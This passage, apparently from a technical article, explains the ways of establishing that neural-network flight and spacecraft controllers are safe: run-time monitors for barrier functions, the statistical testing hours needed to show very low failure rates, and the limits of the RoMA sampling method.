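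The monitor gives a sound guarantee if every check finishes before the next update and looks far enough ahead to cover two updates plus the time the fail-safe response needs.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another, with updates every 0.1 seconds. Full verification took 50 seconds for a barrier function with two layers of 8 neurons and timed out after two hours for one with eight layers of 16. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per update on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. This average doesn't establish the guarantee, because a single late check would break it. The researchers acknowledge that checks can take longer near the edge of the safe region, where a timely answer matters most.

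The choice of time horizon is also a compromise. A longer horizon gives earlier warnings but includes faulty areas that the satellite might never enter, while a short one may leave the backup too little time to act. For a barrier function already known to be faulty, the monitor raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and in 181 with a 20-second horizon.

The tested monitor handles only ReLU barrier functions because it relies on their being piecewise linear. The general method allows other verifiers, so linear bounds could extend the monitor to tanh, but someone would have to show that these bounds can be computed fast enough.

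### Replacing proof with statistics

Statistical testing works with any activation function. It can cover the complete system, including compiled code and sensors, so it can reveal faults that a proof about the network would miss. But showing that a failure is extremely rare takes a very large number of tests. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a limit of one failure per billion hours for a function as critical as flight control.

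If failures occur independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\lambda$, engineers need this probability to be at most 0.05:

$$e^{-\lambda T}\le0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\ge\frac{\ln20}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3.0}{\lambda}.$$

Showing by testing that a system's failure rate is no more than one in a billion per hour requires 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand copies running day and night would need about 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the network would normally restart the count.

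The usual targets for large aircraft are less strict when a failure would do less harm:

| Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

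A hundred copies running at once could complete the 300,000 hours of testing needed to support the target for a major failure in about four months. Because regulators currently limit neural networks to less critical functions, this is the strongest reply to the claim that statistics can't support certification. However, the targets apply to whole aircraft functions, and aviation rules don't normally give software its own failure rate. An applicant would still have to persuade the regulator to accept the calculation as evidence.

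Simulation is much faster than flight. A controller that updates ten times per second issues about $10^{14}$ commands in 3 billion hours. At 20 microseconds per command, a thousand processors could compute them in 25 days, not counting the time to simulate the aircraft. But if the simulator omitted a dangerous situation that occurs once in a million hours, the real failure rate could be a thousand times the limit.

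Levy and Perl recommend RoMA, a method that uses far fewer samples. It makes random changes to an input and records the network's score for the highest-scoring wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal distribution to these scores and uses it to estimate how often a wrong answer would score above a chosen threshold. On ACAS Xu networks, its estimates were within 1% of exact results and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours.

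That accuracy doesn't justify a claim about one failure in a billion. On a normal curve, an event that rare lies six standard deviations from the average, far beyond nearly all the samples. If one input in a million falls in a narrow region where the network fails, ten thousand samples would miss that region 99% of the time, and the scores could still look normally distributed. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some scores don't follow a normal distribution, even after a correction.

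A run-time monitor can reduce the amount of testing. If the monitor and backup fail to handle at most one dangerous command in 10,000, the network could give a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours and still meet the limit of one accident in a billion hours. Engineers would then need 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous command, instead of 3 billion hours without an accident. This calculation assumes that the network fails independently of the monitor and backup. If the network and monitor rely on the same sensor, one bad reading could cause a dangerous command and stop the monitor from detecting it.
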